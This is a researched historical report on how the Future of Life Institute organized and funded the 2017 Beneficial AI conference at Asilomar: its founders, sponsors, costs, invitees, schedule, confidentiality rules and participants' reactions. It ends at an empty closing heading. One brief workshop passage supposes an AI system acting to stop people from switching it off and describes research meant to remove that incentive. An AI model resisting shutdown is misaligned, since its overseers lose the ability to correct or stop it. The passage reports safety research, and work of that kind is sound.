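# How the Future of Life Institute Organized the Beneficial AI 2017 Conference at Asilomar

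## Why did the Future of Life Institute hold a second AI conference?

Beneficial AI 2017 was a private conference on how to make artificial intelligence (AI) benefit humanity. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a small nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, held it from 5 to 8 January 2017 at the Asilomar Conference Grounds in Pacific Grove, California. Researchers, company leaders, economists, lawyers and philosophers attended. The meeting produced the Asilomar AI Principles, 23 short statements on AI research, ethics and long-term issues. At least 90% of the participants supported each one, according to *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (Future of Life Institute, 2017). FLI's event page, *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017), called the conference a "sequel" to one that FLI had held in Puerto Rico two years earlier. Most of the reasons for a second meeting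 came from what followed the first.

The fullest account is the epilogue of *Life 3.0* (2017) by Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who co-founded FLI and was its president. Tegmark writes that he was composing it on a flight from San Francisco to Boston on 9 January 2017, the day after the conference closed. He must have finished it later, because he mentions that more than a thousand AI researchers signed the principles after FLI put them online. He writes as an organizer, fond of nearly everyone he describes and delighted with the result. His account agrees well with FLI's own pages and a funder's records on dates and sums, and it reveals more than FLI's press release on one question of motive.

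### The founding of FLI

FLI grew out of Tegmark's New Year's resolution for 2014, which was to stop complaining about anything unless he had thought seriously about what he could do about it himself. He had worried since the age of fourteen, when he learned about the nuclear arms race, that technology was gaining power faster than people were learning to manage it. On a book tour that January, he and his wife, Meia Chita-Tegmark, discussed plans for a nonprofit that would promote the careful use of technology. She insisted on a positive name. Oxford already had a Future of Humanity Institute, so they settled on "Future of Life".

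Recruiting the other founders took about two weeks. On 22 January, over dinner in Santa Cruz, the couple persuaded Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who already ran another nonprofit with Tegmark, the Foundational Questions Institute. Their experience there in running competitions for research grants proved useful. The following week Tegmark visited the London offices of DeepMind, an AI company that Google had just bought for about $650 million, and left feeling that its attempt to "solve intelligence" might succeed. The next evening he described the plan over Skype to Jaan Tallinn, who had helped create Skype. Within an hour Tallinn had agreed to donate up to $100,000 a year. The last founder, Viktoriya Krakovna, was a Harvard graduate student whom Tegmark wanted to lead a team of young volunteers. She joined in early February, and the five celebrated FLI's incorporation on 23 May.

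Volunteers did most of the work in those years. For instance, they checked signatures on open letters by hand, working in shifts between India and Boston to remove fake entries such as "HAL 9000". Tegmark is proud of this. Open Philanthropy, a California charity that worked closely with FLI in 2015, was impressed by how much FLI had achieved in six months, but considered the all-volunteer model "somewhat risky in general", even though it kept expenses low.

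### The Puerto Rico conference

FLI spent most of the rest of 2014 preparing its first conference, held in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) states that the goal was to find research directions that would "help maximize the future benefits of AI while avoiding pitfalls". Tegmark wanted to move the conversation "from worrying to working".

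Government agencies were funding essentially no AI safety research, meaning research on making AI systems do what people intend without causing serious harm. Tegmark thought that people were spending too much effort on how worried to be about AI safety, a question on which they were unlikely to agree. Two researchers could hold opposite views on superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks) and still agree that a given project was worth starting now. So before the meeting, FLI collected ideas for specific research projects from around the world. With help from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook, a group of volunteers condensed these into a document of research priorities.

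The participants revised the document, and almost all of them signed an open letter endorsing research to keep AI beneficial. More than eight thousand people added their names online. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) records that they included research leaders at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft and the founders of DeepMind. The letter was mildly worded. Tegmark notes that "pitfalls" was its most alarming word, though some newspapers still ran the story with pictures of murderous robots.

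*The future of artificial intelligence*, a blog post from the Cambridge research centre CRASSH, named the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) as FLI's co-organizer and Tallinn, one of CSER's founders, as the funder. Tegmark hardly mentions CSER in his account of the conference.

The money for research came from Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX and Tesla. In August 2014 Musk had recommended Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Tegmark got in touch, and within weeks Musk had agreed to join FLI's scientific advisory board, to attend the conference and perhaps to pay for a research program. He nearly backed out on 27 December, when he told Tegmark by phone that he didn't think the program would work, because it might create a false sense of security and let reckless researchers press ahead while only talking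 about safety. Tegmark replied that making AI safety respectable and drawing more AI researchers into it would do a great deal of good. After the call dropped, Musk emailed an offer of $5 million over three years and wondered whether to make it $10 million.

Musk announced the gift to the participants on the evening of 4 January but did not give the amount, because SpaceX had a rocket launch two days later and did not want a competing news story. The amount, $10 million, became public on 15 January. CSER (2015) reported that most of it would go to technical research and the rest to work on AI in fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy.

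If Tegmark has his dates right, Musk offered to pay for the program six days before the conference opened, too early for the signatures on the letter to have prompted the offer. But in FLI's press release that summer, Kumar wrote that "seeing that widespread agreement" among the signatories had moved Musk to pay for it. In his own statement, Musk also pointed to the researchers who were calling AI safety important. The prospect of broad support may well have influenced him, since FLI had been describing its plans to him for months.

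### The grant competition

FLI opened applications about a week after the public announcement. *AI grant results* (Tegmark, 2015) reports that FLI had received about 300 applications by the end of March, requesting about $100 million in total. Reviewers invited roughly the strongest quarter of applicants to send full proposals by 17 May. On 1 July FLI named 37 winning teams, about one in eight applicants, and planned to give them about $7 million in total.

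Musk's gift covered $6 million of that. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 after its staff read the first-round applications and concluded that FLI would otherwise have to turn away promising ones. The extra money also solved a scheduling problem. FLI had to spend Musk's gift at a rate of $2 million a year for three years, so it could not use the whole sum if it backed any projects that lasted only one or two years. Open Philanthropy's grant did not have that restriction.

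Three of the winning teams were working on ways for AI systems to learn what people want by watching how they behave. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University wanted AI systems to explain their decisions, and Heather Roff was studying how to keep AI-driven weapons under meaningful human control. Other grants funded an economist's study of AI and a new policy research center run jointly from Oxford and Cambridge.

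Tegmark writes that the response "blew us away". Open Philanthropy was also pleased, and described the competition as the first to seek out mainstream academic work on the subject. But it found significantly fewer very strong proposals in the first round than FLI's estimate had implied, and it suspected that FLI had been less frank about weaknesses because it wanted to raise money from Open Philanthropy. The schedule was tight. Some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew between rounds, possibly because the grants were too small to justify the effort, and deep learning, then among the most active areas of AI research, was somewhat under-represented. The $100 million in requests is good evidence that many researchers were willing to work on AI safety if somebody paid them, but weaker evidence of how much good work was ready to begin.

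### What had changed by 2017

Most of the funded projects were due to start by September 2015 and could run for up to three years, so by January 2017 FLI had dozens of research teams well into their work at universities and institutes in several countries. They had studied some of the topics listed for research in Puerto Rico two years earlier. FLI brought grant winners to Asilomar for a two-day workshop just before the main conference so that they could, in Conn's words, "highlight and discuss the progress with their grants".

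There were also far more published opinions about AI. Amazon, DeepMind, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft had formed an industry partnership and issued its founding tenets. Musk and other entrepreneurs had launched OpenAI, then a nonprofit, with a billion-dollar commitment. The US government, Stanford University and the engineers' organization IEEE had each published a long report with recommendations, and Tegmark mentions dozens of other reports and position papers. These documents overlapped, and some contradicted each other. FLI's team read them and condensed them into a draft list of principles to test on the people coming to Asilomar.

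Tegmark doubts that FLI could have done this earlier. He writes that there was "no way" the participants in Puerto Rico would have adopted principles that mention superintelligence and existential risk (risk to humanity's survival or its long-term future). The mild language of the 2015 letter supports his judgment.

In other respects, FLI repeated a format it liked. The Puerto Rico program went from the economic effects of AI to human-level AI, then to a session titled "science or fiction?" on what might follow human-level AI, and finally to law and ethics. The main sessions at Asilomar covered the same subjects in the same order, and one kept the "science or fiction" title.

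### The stated aims

People at FLI have described the purpose of the second conference in ways that don't quite match. Conn, writing four days after it ended, said only in general terms that the participants discussed the opportunities and challenges of AI and the steps that could make it beneficial. She mentioned the principles as something that "resulted from the conference". In its post on the principles, FLI said the purpose was to discern the AI community's shared vision for AI, "should it exist". Tegmark similarly said that FLI wanted to learn "what, if anything, this diverse community agreed on".

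By that description, the conference was an inquiry that might have found no agreement. But in the same post, dated 18 January 2017, FLI calls the principles "one of the most influential sets of governance principles", which nobody could have known ten days after the meeting. Someone has evidently revised the text, so "should it exist" may also be a later addition.

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) is a more reliable source for what the organizers were saying at the time. In it, they wrote that small groups had met to discuss "what basic principles we could all agree on". FLI had sent participants its draft list of principles and asked for comments in the month before the conference, so principles were on the agenda from the start. The organizers didn't know how many principles would win wide support, and Tegmark writes that the level of agreement astonished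 them.

### The choice of Asilomar

Asilomar was already well known to scientists. In February 1975, according to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, leading molecular biologists met there to debate the risks of recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genetic material from different organisms. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, studied that meeting for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, to see what people preparing for advanced AI could learn from it. The conference ended a voluntary moratorium that biologists had observed on some experiments since 1974. It also recommended safety guidelines, which the US National Institutes of Health then made a condition of its funding. Grace found the situation only partly similar to that of AI. In both cases the risks were new and hard to assess, but the biologists were dealing with experiments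 they could already do, whereas most work on AI risk concerned dangers at least fifteen years away. The biologists also had more eminent scientists on their side. The feared dangers turned out to be almost non-existent, so we can't tell from the episode whether the precautions would have worked.

No organizer appears to have said publicly why FLI chose Asilomar, and neither Tegmark's epilogue nor FLI's own posts about the conference explain the choice. FLI may have chosen it for its history, as the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, did in February 2009, when it held a meeting there on the long-term future of AI as a deliberate echo of the 1975 conference. Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, who led the association's study, later sat on the scientific committees of both FLI conferences, and Grace attended both. The choice may also have been a matter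 of convenience, since Aguirre worked at the University of California, Santa Cruz, just across Monterey Bay. The parallel with 1975 is loose, because Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars* describes an "Asilomar" as a process in which scientists call for a moratorium on their research until they can meet to sort out the issues, and no moratorium on AI research preceded the 2017 meeting.

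## Who organized, paid for and attended the meeting?

A small group of FLI founders and staff organized the conference, with support from a committee of well-known researchers. Conn lists seven people on a scientific organizing committee and nine as local organizers. Tegmark is the only person on both lists.

### The organizers

Most of the scientific committee's seven members had senior positions in AI research. They included Russell and his textbook co-author, Peter Norvig, who was director of research at Google. Francesca Rossi, of IBM and the University of Padua, was president of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, one of the field's main academic meetings. Horvitz, of Microsoft, and Selman, of Cornell, had led the study behind the 2009 Asilomar meeting. The other two members were Tegmark and Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at MIT's business school.

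An AI researcher could see from these names that the meeting had respectable backing. It's less clear what the committee did, since neither Conn nor Tegmark describes any decision it made. Six of the seven members spoke at the conference, and Rossi, Russell and Selman also presented their FLI-funded research at the workshop beforehand. The seventh, Horvitz, is in neither the program nor the list of participants, so he probably didn't attend.

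The work of the nine local organizers is better documented. Tegmark, Chita-Tegmark, Aguirre and Krakovna were founders of FLI. Three others introduced themselves in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2016* (2016), a podcast released six days before the conference: Ariel Conn, director of media and communications; Lucas Perry, a project coordinator; and Richard Mallah, director of AI projects. In the same podcast, Krakovna mentioned that she had recently taken a job at DeepMind, working on AI safety. The other two organizers were Tucker Davey, a member of FLI's core team, and János Krámar, who had helped to write the research priorities document for Puerto Rico.

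According to the Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* (2017), the conference was one of its biggest projects of 2016 and took many months to prepare. Perry and Aguirre did much of the early work on the draft principles. As part of the same effort, Mallah mapped the field of AI safety research with advice from its researchers, arranging hundreds of technical topics in a hierarchy with nearly five hundred references. At Asilomar, Tegmark gave the welcome address, and he, Chita-Tegmark and Aguirre cut short their sleep and lunches to prepare material for the next discussion. FLI's annual reports and Tegmark's epilogue don't explain who booked the site, arranged travel or sent the invitations.

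Jaan Tallinn is the only founder not among the local organizers. Conn lists him as a sponsor. He spoke in the session on superintelligence and moderated a panel at the workshop. As a member of FLI's board, he had some formal responsibility for its work, but there is no sign that he helped run the event.

None of the five founders received any pay from FLI in 2016 or 2017, according to *Future Of Life Institute*, a summary of the nonprofit's tax filings by the American news organization ProPublica. FLI had a few full-time employees by then, but in its report for 2016 it credited the unpaid board and volunteers with most of its leadership and administration.

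### The sponsors

Conn thanks five sponsors: Alexander Tamas, a technology investor; the Center for Brains, Minds, and Machines, a research center based at MIT; Elon Musk; Jaan Tallinn; and the Open Philanthropy Project (later Open Philanthropy). She does not give amounts. FLI's annual reports do not separate Musk's support for the conference from his earlier gift for research grants.

The sponsors also took part in the meeting. Musk and Tallinn were on the superintelligence panel. Tamas and Tomaso Poggio, who directed the MIT center, are in the group photograph. Holden Karnofsky, the head of Open Philanthropy, is on the list of participants.

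FLI thanked Tamas by name in its 2016 annual report but not in its 2017 report, so he probably gave his money before the conference. Neither report mentions the MIT center among the donors.

In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave FLI $100,000 for general support and published its reasons on a page that FLI's staff reviewed beforehand. FLI was planning four main activities that year. It wanted about $150,000 for a two-person communications staff, $100,000 for a campaign against investment in nuclear weapons and $20,000 for travel to other organizations' AI events. It also planned to hold a second AI safety conference in 2016, at an estimated cost of at least $150,000.

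Open Philanthropy liked the conference plan better than some of FLI's other plans. Its staff were doubtful about the news operation and more doubtful about the nuclear campaign, but they had attended the Puerto Rico meeting and thought it had led prominent people with no previous interest in AI safety to take the subject more seriously. However, FLI told them it expected to pay for the conference from other sources.

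FLI thanked Open Philanthropy as a sponsor, but Open Philanthropy's list of its grants to FLI includes no grant specifically for a conference. The list does include another $100,000 for general support in 2017, which FLI could spend as it liked. FLI may have used some of this money for the Asilomar meeting, or it may have thanked Open Philanthropy simply for supporting the institute in general.

### The cost

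FLI's figure of $150,000 was an early minimum for a conference it still expected to hold in 2016. FLI does not appear to have explained why it held the meeting in January 2017 instead. Its annual reports do not state the conference's final cost, but they allow a rough estimate of what FLI spent.

In 2016 FLI spent $2.6 million, of which 6%, or about $156,000, went on AI conferences and workshops, "mainly" on preparing for Asilomar. The Future of Life Institute's *2017 Annual Report* (2018) also describes that year's conference spending as "mainly" for Asilomar. That spending was between 3% and 6% of about $2 million, or roughly $60,000 to $120,000. Over the two years, FLI spent between about $215,000 and $275,000 on conferences of all kinds, most of it on this one.

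So FLI probably spent more than its original minimum, which would be unsurprising since the meeting was twice the size of the one in Puerto Rico. But the total could overstate or understate the full cost, because it includes some money for other events and leaves out anything that sponsors or participants paid for directly. It may also leave out staff time, which FLI could have counted under another heading. ProPublica's summary gives FLI's total expenses as $2,713,185 in 2016 and $1,952,106 in 2017, without a separate figure for conferences. The full tax form has a line for conferences and meetings, which may give a firmer number.

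### The number of participants

The caption to the group photograph on Conn's page names 156 people, of whom 82 were standing, 58 were sitting and 16 were "not in photo". It also has a question mark in the standing row, between Tucker Davey and the researcher Jacob Steinhardt, for somebody whom FLI evidently couldn't identify. People who mention the conference usually say that "more than 100" attended, which is true but low.

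Conn's list omits two speakers who are on the program, DeepMind head Demis Hassabis and Rao Kambhampati, the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark names both among six people who arrived after the photograph. The other four were Musk, Larry Page of Google, Guru Banavar of IBM and Anthony Romero of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). Adding Hassabis and Kambhampati brings the total to 158 named people and one unnamed.

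This fits the Future of Life Institute's statement, in its report for 2016, that about 160 people attended. A year later, the institute gave the number as 146 without explaining the difference. The lower figure may leave out people who came only for the grant winners' workshop, or some of the institute's team, but leaving out all nine local organizers would only bring the total down to 150. About 160 is the better figure for everyone who came to Asilomar that week, because there are names to support it.

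Conn gives affiliations only for speakers, so they are the people who can be sorted most reliably. The main program lists 51 of them, not counting the workshop. Each speaker appears once in the table below. Anyone with a company post is under companies, even if they also worked at a university, as Yann LeCun of Facebook and New York University did.

| Kind of institution | Speakers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
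| Universities and academic laboratories | 21 | Yoshua Bengio (Montreal), Margaret Boden (Sussex), Jeffrey Sachs (Columbia) |
| Companies | 16 | Tom Gruber (Apple), Andrew Ng (Baidu), Reid Hoffman (LinkedIn) |
| Nonprofits | 9 | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Steve Goose (Human Rights Watch), Anthony Romero (ACLU) |
| Government and United Nations bodies | 2 | Jason Matheny (the US intelligence research agency IARPA), Irakli Beridze (the UN's crime and justice research institute) |
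| No affiliation given | 3 | Daniel Kahneman, Sam Harris, Matt Scherer |

Half of the company speakers came from Google or its subsidiary DeepMind. Government had few representatives, although the meeting devoted a morning to law and policy.

The speakers were not typical of the participants as a whole. Many of the less famous participants came from small organizations working on long-term risks from AI. The Cambridge center's own account, *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017), records that all three of its co-founders spoke and that its executive director attended. Several people came from the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and several more, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Nonprofits and specialist research centers therefore probably made up a larger share of all participants than the table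 shows.

### The invitations

FLI chose whom to invite, but it doesn't appear to have published its criteria, and Tegmark doesn't explain how his team drew up the list. He says that before the 2015 Puerto Rico meeting he phoned or Skyped large numbers of AI researchers himself, hoping that once enough of them had agreed to come, others would follow. He may have done the same for Asilomar, but he doesn't say so.

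FLI had more people to draw on the second time, because it was already bringing its grant winners to the workshop and could invite back those who had been to Puerto Rico. Six of the eight members of the Puerto Rico panel on superintelligence are on the Asilomar list: Musk, Yudkowsky, Selman, Mallah, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Shane Legg of DeepMind.

FLI's team had also spent much of 2016 at other people's conferences. On FLI's podcast, Chita-Tegmark recalled two at New York University, one organized by LeCun and the other by the philosopher David Chalmers. At LeCun's, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman silenced the audience by asking whether human-level AI would make them happy. All three men came to Asilomar, where Kahneman took part in a conversation titled "What makes people happy?". His question in New York probably led to the invitation. Krakovna had been on a panel in Oxford with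 Hassabis, Soares and the philosopher Toby Ord, who all came to Asilomar too.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who attended, described his invitation the following month in Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI*. He tried to decline, telling the organizers that he was "totally unqualified" because he had never programmed anything more complicated than "Hello World". They replied that they wanted people from diverse fields because the meeting would cover risks ranging from unemployment and drones to superintelligence. On the way from the airport, he and his girlfriend shared a car with two computer science professors, the inventor of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, and a former weapons inspector who had argued with Saddam Hussein.

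Alexander suspected that the varied program also helped AI researchers who were still wary of being seen to take superintelligence seriously, since they could tell their friends they were going for the sessions on jobs. FLI did not give this as a reason for the mix. It did boast in its 2017 report that Asilomar had drawn "even more high-level participants" than Puerto Rico.

### The people who were missing

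Bill Hibbard, who writes on the safety and ethics of AI, was invited to Puerto Rico but not to Asilomar. He objected to the principles soon after FLI published them, in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (2017). Two of the 23 principles call for transparency, one about the causes of harm from AI systems and the other about their role in court decisions. Hibbard considered these much too narrow and wanted the owners of every advanced AI system to tell the public what it was for and how it worked.

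Hibbard argued that advanced systems would affect people in ways too complex and subtle for them to notice. A company could use the same personal data to serve its customers and to manipulate them. The principles also left much open. For example, they asked for AI to fit human values without explaining how to settle conflicts between people whose values differ. Hibbard argued that unless the public knew what the systems were doing, it would have to trust "technology elites" to fill these gaps fairly. He recognized that disclosure might help people with bad intentions, but thought a lack of data would hold them back more than a lack of algorithms.

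Hibbard had argued for this kind of transparency in a 2016 article with several co-authors, including David Hanson, the founder of Hanson Robotics, and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. None of the three is on Conn's list. Hibbard, who refused to sign, wrote that if FLI had invited any of them, they could have argued for a strong transparency principle.

Hibbard has a point, because participants could propose and rewrite principles, and people who weren't there could not. Three more votes among about 160 would hardly have mattered, though, and we can't tell whether his proposal would have won enough support. According to Alexander, the participants talked about transparency a good deal, but mostly about getting AI systems to give understandable reasons for their decisions. Hibbard's proposal would have been harder on the companies at the meeting, because it would have required them to disclose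 what their systems were for.

Alexander noticed that the participants were mostly Americans and Europeans, and that although some had good connections in their own governments, they realized they lacked similar contacts among AI researchers in China and Russia. The program supports his account. Of the main speakers whose affiliations Conn gives, only Ng worked for an organization based outside North America and Europe, the Chinese company Baidu, and he ran its research from California. Two researchers based in Australia, Toby Walsh and Ramana Kumar, spoke at the workshop.

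The gap mattered because some of the lawyers and political scientists at the meeting were worried about an AI arms race. If two teams were equally close to superintelligence and the winner stood to gain a great deal, both would be tempted to skip safety testing. Regulation might prevent this within one country, but preventing it between countries would take cooperation, which researchers who already knew each other could help start. Slate Star Codex's author asked any Chinese or Russian AI scientists among his readers to get in touch so that he could direct them to the right people.

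## How was the week arranged, and how did participants judge it?

FLI ran two meetings back to back, according to Conn's timetable. The grant winners' workshop opened with a reception on the evening of Tuesday 3 January and ran for the next two days. A reception on Thursday evening closed the workshop and opened the main conference, which ended with lunch on Sunday 8 January. The main sessions ran from nine until noon and from three until six.

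| Session | Subject | Some of the speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday morning (workshop) | Value learning | Stuart Russell, Francesca Rossi, Owain Evans |
| Wednesday afternoon (workshop) | Verification, safe self-modification and complexity | Bart Selman, Stefano Ermon, Katja Grace |
| Thursday morning (workshop) | Control and the handling of uncertainty | Thomas Dietterich, Percy Liang, Paul Christiano |
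| Thursday afternoon (workshop) | Governance, ethics and education | Nick Bostrom, Peter Asaro, Anna Salamon |
| Friday morning | Progress since Puerto Rico in AI, economics and law | Erik Brynjolfsson, Yoshua Bengio, Ryan Calo |
| Friday afternoon | Economics | Daniela Rus, Jeffrey Sachs, Daniel Kahneman |
| Saturday morning | Human-level AI | Demis Hassabis, Ray Kurzweil, Yann LeCun |
| Saturday afternoon | Superintelligence | Shane Legg, Jaan Tallinn, Elon Musk |
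| Sunday morning | Law, policy and ethics | Matt Scherer, Sam Altman, Margaret Boden |

Anyone who came for the whole week could have heard 28 hours of talks and panels in five days.

### The grant winners' workshop

In three of the four workshop sessions, five to seven grant winners gave talks and then held a panel discussion on where their research should go next. The subjects were mostly technical and included value learning (getting AI systems to work out what people want) and verification (proving mathematically that a system will behave as its designers intend).

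In his notes for Slate Star Codex, Alexander described inverse reinforcement learning as the cutting edge of work on AI goals. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a system for behavior that serves a given goal, while the inverse method infers the goal from the behavior. A system could use it to learn people's values by watching them, though this is difficult because people often act against their values.

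Alexander also described a proposal for systems that treat a reward as imperfect evidence of what people want. Such a system would have less reason to stop someone from switching it off, because that person might understand human values better than it did. Technical attendees seemed to think this was possible, but only if researchers rebuilt reinforcement learning from the ground up.

FLI also scheduled panels on broader questions, including whether anyone would ever build human-level AI and whether an AI that kept improving itself would advance quickly, slowly or not at all. On Thursday a "red team", a group that looks for weaknesses, discussed what could go wrong with artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level AI). Its members included Yudkowsky and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI. The workshop ended with discussions of how to train new safety researchers and how to predict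 the course of AI.

Tegmark remembers watching slide after slide of mathematical symbols. Moshe Vardi, a Rice University professor who spoke in the governance session, joked that he knew FLI had established a field of AI safety research once the meetings got boring. Tegmark took it as a compliment, because the researchers now had results to show each other.

### The main conference

On Friday morning Tegmark welcomed the participants, five speakers reviewed what had happened since Puerto Rico, and everybody posed for the group photograph. The afternoon was about how to grow richer through automation without leaving people short of income or purpose. Alexander found most of the economists convinced that technology was already putting people out of work. One compared workers to horses, whose numbers rose with the stirrup and the railroad but fell with the car. A new invention may likewise complement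 labor or replace it.

Many of the economists were keen on teaching unemployed truck drivers to code. Alexander wanted to ask how this would work when 30–50% of children fail high school algebra, but the panel had moved on by the time he looked up the figure.

Saturday was about more advanced AI. In the morning, three speakers and a panel of eight considered whether and when researchers would build human-level AI, and how to make future systems more robust against malfunctions and hacking. The afternoon session on superintelligence included a panel of nine. In *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*, a New York Times article, Metz (2018) described the panelists passing a microphone along the row to say whether superintelligence was possible. Each said yes until the microphone reached Musk, who said no. The audience laughed because everybody knew he thought it was possible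 and very dangerous. He later said that people were heading for "either superintelligence or civilization ending". A panel of six then discussed what technical researchers could do now about superintelligence.

FLI packed two talks and three panels on law, policy and ethics, with seventeen panelists in total, into three hours on Sunday morning. Participants left after lunch.

### Meals, breakout sessions and lodging

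Breakfast started at 7:30 each day and lunch at noon. On the two full days, participants split into small groups from one until three, and some of these groups discussed the draft principles. Dinner began at six, with a banquet on Saturday that lasted until ten.

The routine closely followed the one in Puerto Rico, where the Future of Life Institute had described the early afternoon as "free play/breakout sessions on the beach". Each afternoon, the Puerto Rico groups then spent fifteen minutes reporting to everyone else, but the Asilomar timetable has no slot for this.

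Little is known about travel and lodging. Alexander shared a car from San Francisco airport, roughly a hundred miles away, and Tegmark flew home from San Francisco the day after the conference. Participants probably slept at Asilomar, which has guest rooms and which Metz calls a hotel, but neither Conn nor Alexander mentions where people slept. Alexander jokes about the "free food", so FLI or its sponsors presumably paid for the meals.

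### Journalists and confidentiality

FLI had barred journalists from its Puerto Rico conference and imposed the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. FLI explained on the conference's page that it wanted "candid and constructive discussions". It also described a stricter version of the rule, under which nobody would share a person's talk or statements without permission.

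Tegmark gives a fuller reason. In the autumn of 2014 he watched Musk talk about space exploration for an hour at MIT. At the end a student asked about AI, and Musk replied that "we are summoning the demon". Most news organizations reported only that remark. Tegmark concluded that journalists had a commercial motive to stress division, because controversy attracted audiences and advertising, while FLI was trying to find common ground. He also thought that provocative quotations without context made researchers angry with one another.

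He used the rule to encourage candor, and in Puerto Rico he also used it to keep Musk's donation out of the news until after the SpaceX launch.

FLI had an informal confidentiality agreement called the "FrieNDA", a play on "friend" and "NDA" (non-disclosure agreement). Conn doesn't give its terms, but she says it is why FLI posted videos and slides only with the speaker's approval. According to Alexander, the conference also discouraged blow-by-blow accounts of who said what, so that people wouldn't worry about being misreported. He followed this in his own account, where he praised the Harvard philosopher who led his discussion group but didn't name him.

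Nearly all the speakers at the main conference agreed to publication. FLI posted videos of every panel, and the only named talks without a video or slides are those by Shane Legg and Heather Roff. It posted slides for most of the workshop talks, but no workshop videos.

FLI does not appear to have said whether it barred journalists again. Tegmark mentions the ban only at the Puerto Rico conference, and Conn doesn't mention the press. Metz calls Asilomar a "private gathering" but does not say whether he was there, and his account of the panel could have come from FLI's video. FLI probably kept reporters out, because it controlled the invitations and Tegmark was still glad of the earlier ban when he wrote his book. But it invited Alexander, who had a large blog and was free to publish his impressions.

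The case for privacy was fairly strong. One of the most popular talks at Asilomar was about "breaking the taboo" on AI safety. The speaker described a postdoc who hid his study of the subject from his professor, then learned that the professor was secretly studying it too. People in that position might well have said less in front of a reporter.

Blue and Hogan (2024) argue for more openness in *Getting democracy wrong*. They accept that FLI published the talks and the principles but object that the public had no chance to influence the agenda or the discussion. They also note that a handful of journalists attended the 1975 Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA, so biologists had discussed a frightening technology with the press present. Their account of who attended in 2017 is careless, though their objection to the process doesn't depend on it. They put the number of participants at over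 1,000 and list Meredith Whittaker among the missing critics of the industry, although she is in FLI's group photograph.

Because FLI published so much, outsiders missed little of the main sessions even though the conference was private. They missed more of the breakout sessions, where participants argued over the wording of principles that FLI would then present to the public. Outsiders can read the final text but can't tell who argued for or against each part of it.

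### What the participants thought

On the last morning, Tegmark stood at the side of the auditorium, watching people listen to the panel on AI and law, and was moved by the feeling that they were "all on the same team". In Puerto Rico he had regarded most AI researchers with respect and fear, as people he and his worried colleagues needed to persuade. He was also encouraged by the principles, which he thought would have been impossible in 2015. After the meeting, Musk told him how amazing it was that AI safety had gone from fringe to mainstream in only a few years.

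Alexander also thought the conference was a success, calling it "an amazing experience". He described it as a "coming-out party" for AI safety research. He thought FLI had placed an afternoon on superintelligence among less controversial subjects, so even researchers who doubted the idea came and saw prestigious colleagues applauded for taking AI safety seriously. He believed this created common knowledge that everyone thought the research valuable, "in a way not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed".

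The timetable fits Alexander's description. Superintelligence took up three of the fifteen hours of main sessions, between human-level AI and law. But the Puerto Rico program had put the subjects in the same order, so FLI may simply have reused a plan that had worked.

He also seems to have been right about the agreement. Tegmark points out that all nine members of the superintelligence panel, including Musk, agreed that superintelligence would probably arrive and that safety research was important. But FLI had chosen the panel. LeCun, who had joined other Facebook staff in trying to talk Musk out of his fears over dinner in 2014, spoke in the morning session instead, as did Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence.

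In March 2018 Etzioni told an audience in Palm Springs that it made no sense to spend so much time worrying about superintelligence when AI systems were still so limited. Metz reports that he called the worry "very much a fringe argument" among AI scientists and attributed it to philosophers, social scientists and writers. Etzioni was exaggerating, because Russell, Selman and Legg were all AI scientists. Still, only fourteen months after Musk's remark to Tegmark, a speaker from Asilomar was publicly denying that the subject had become mainstream.

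Some signatories of the principles also had reservations. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with the principle against assuming firm limits on what AI could do. But he told the Future of Life Institute that it bothered him because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was an immediate danger. He was much more worried about job losses and about terrorists using AI to kill people.

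Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, called the conference "an important moment in the development of AI" and praised the AI community's strong leadership. He was not a neutral judge, because his center had helped organize the Puerto Rico meeting.

Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, was less invested in FLI's project. In Conn's *Patrick Lin Interview* (2017), he called the conference "a rare meeting of minds" and was especially pleased to hear from people outside the usual AI circles, such as Sachs and Anthony Romero of the ACLU. He was also impressed by Kurzweil's remark on the superintelligence panel that even perfect AI would leave people with the social and political problem of preventing its abuse.

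But Lin doubted that there was an AI community to agree on anything. Unlike doctors or architects, programmers, roboticists and data scientists had no common training, license or code of ethics, and anyone who could write code could join them. He also told the news site Gizmodo, in remarks reproduced in Stanford CIS's *These 23 Principles Could Help Us Avoid an AI Apocalypse*, that the principles were "a standard-setting exercise in a field that has no cohesive identity". If he was right, Tegmark's team included only the people in the auditorium, who had little power to bind anyone else.

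### What happened to the agreement

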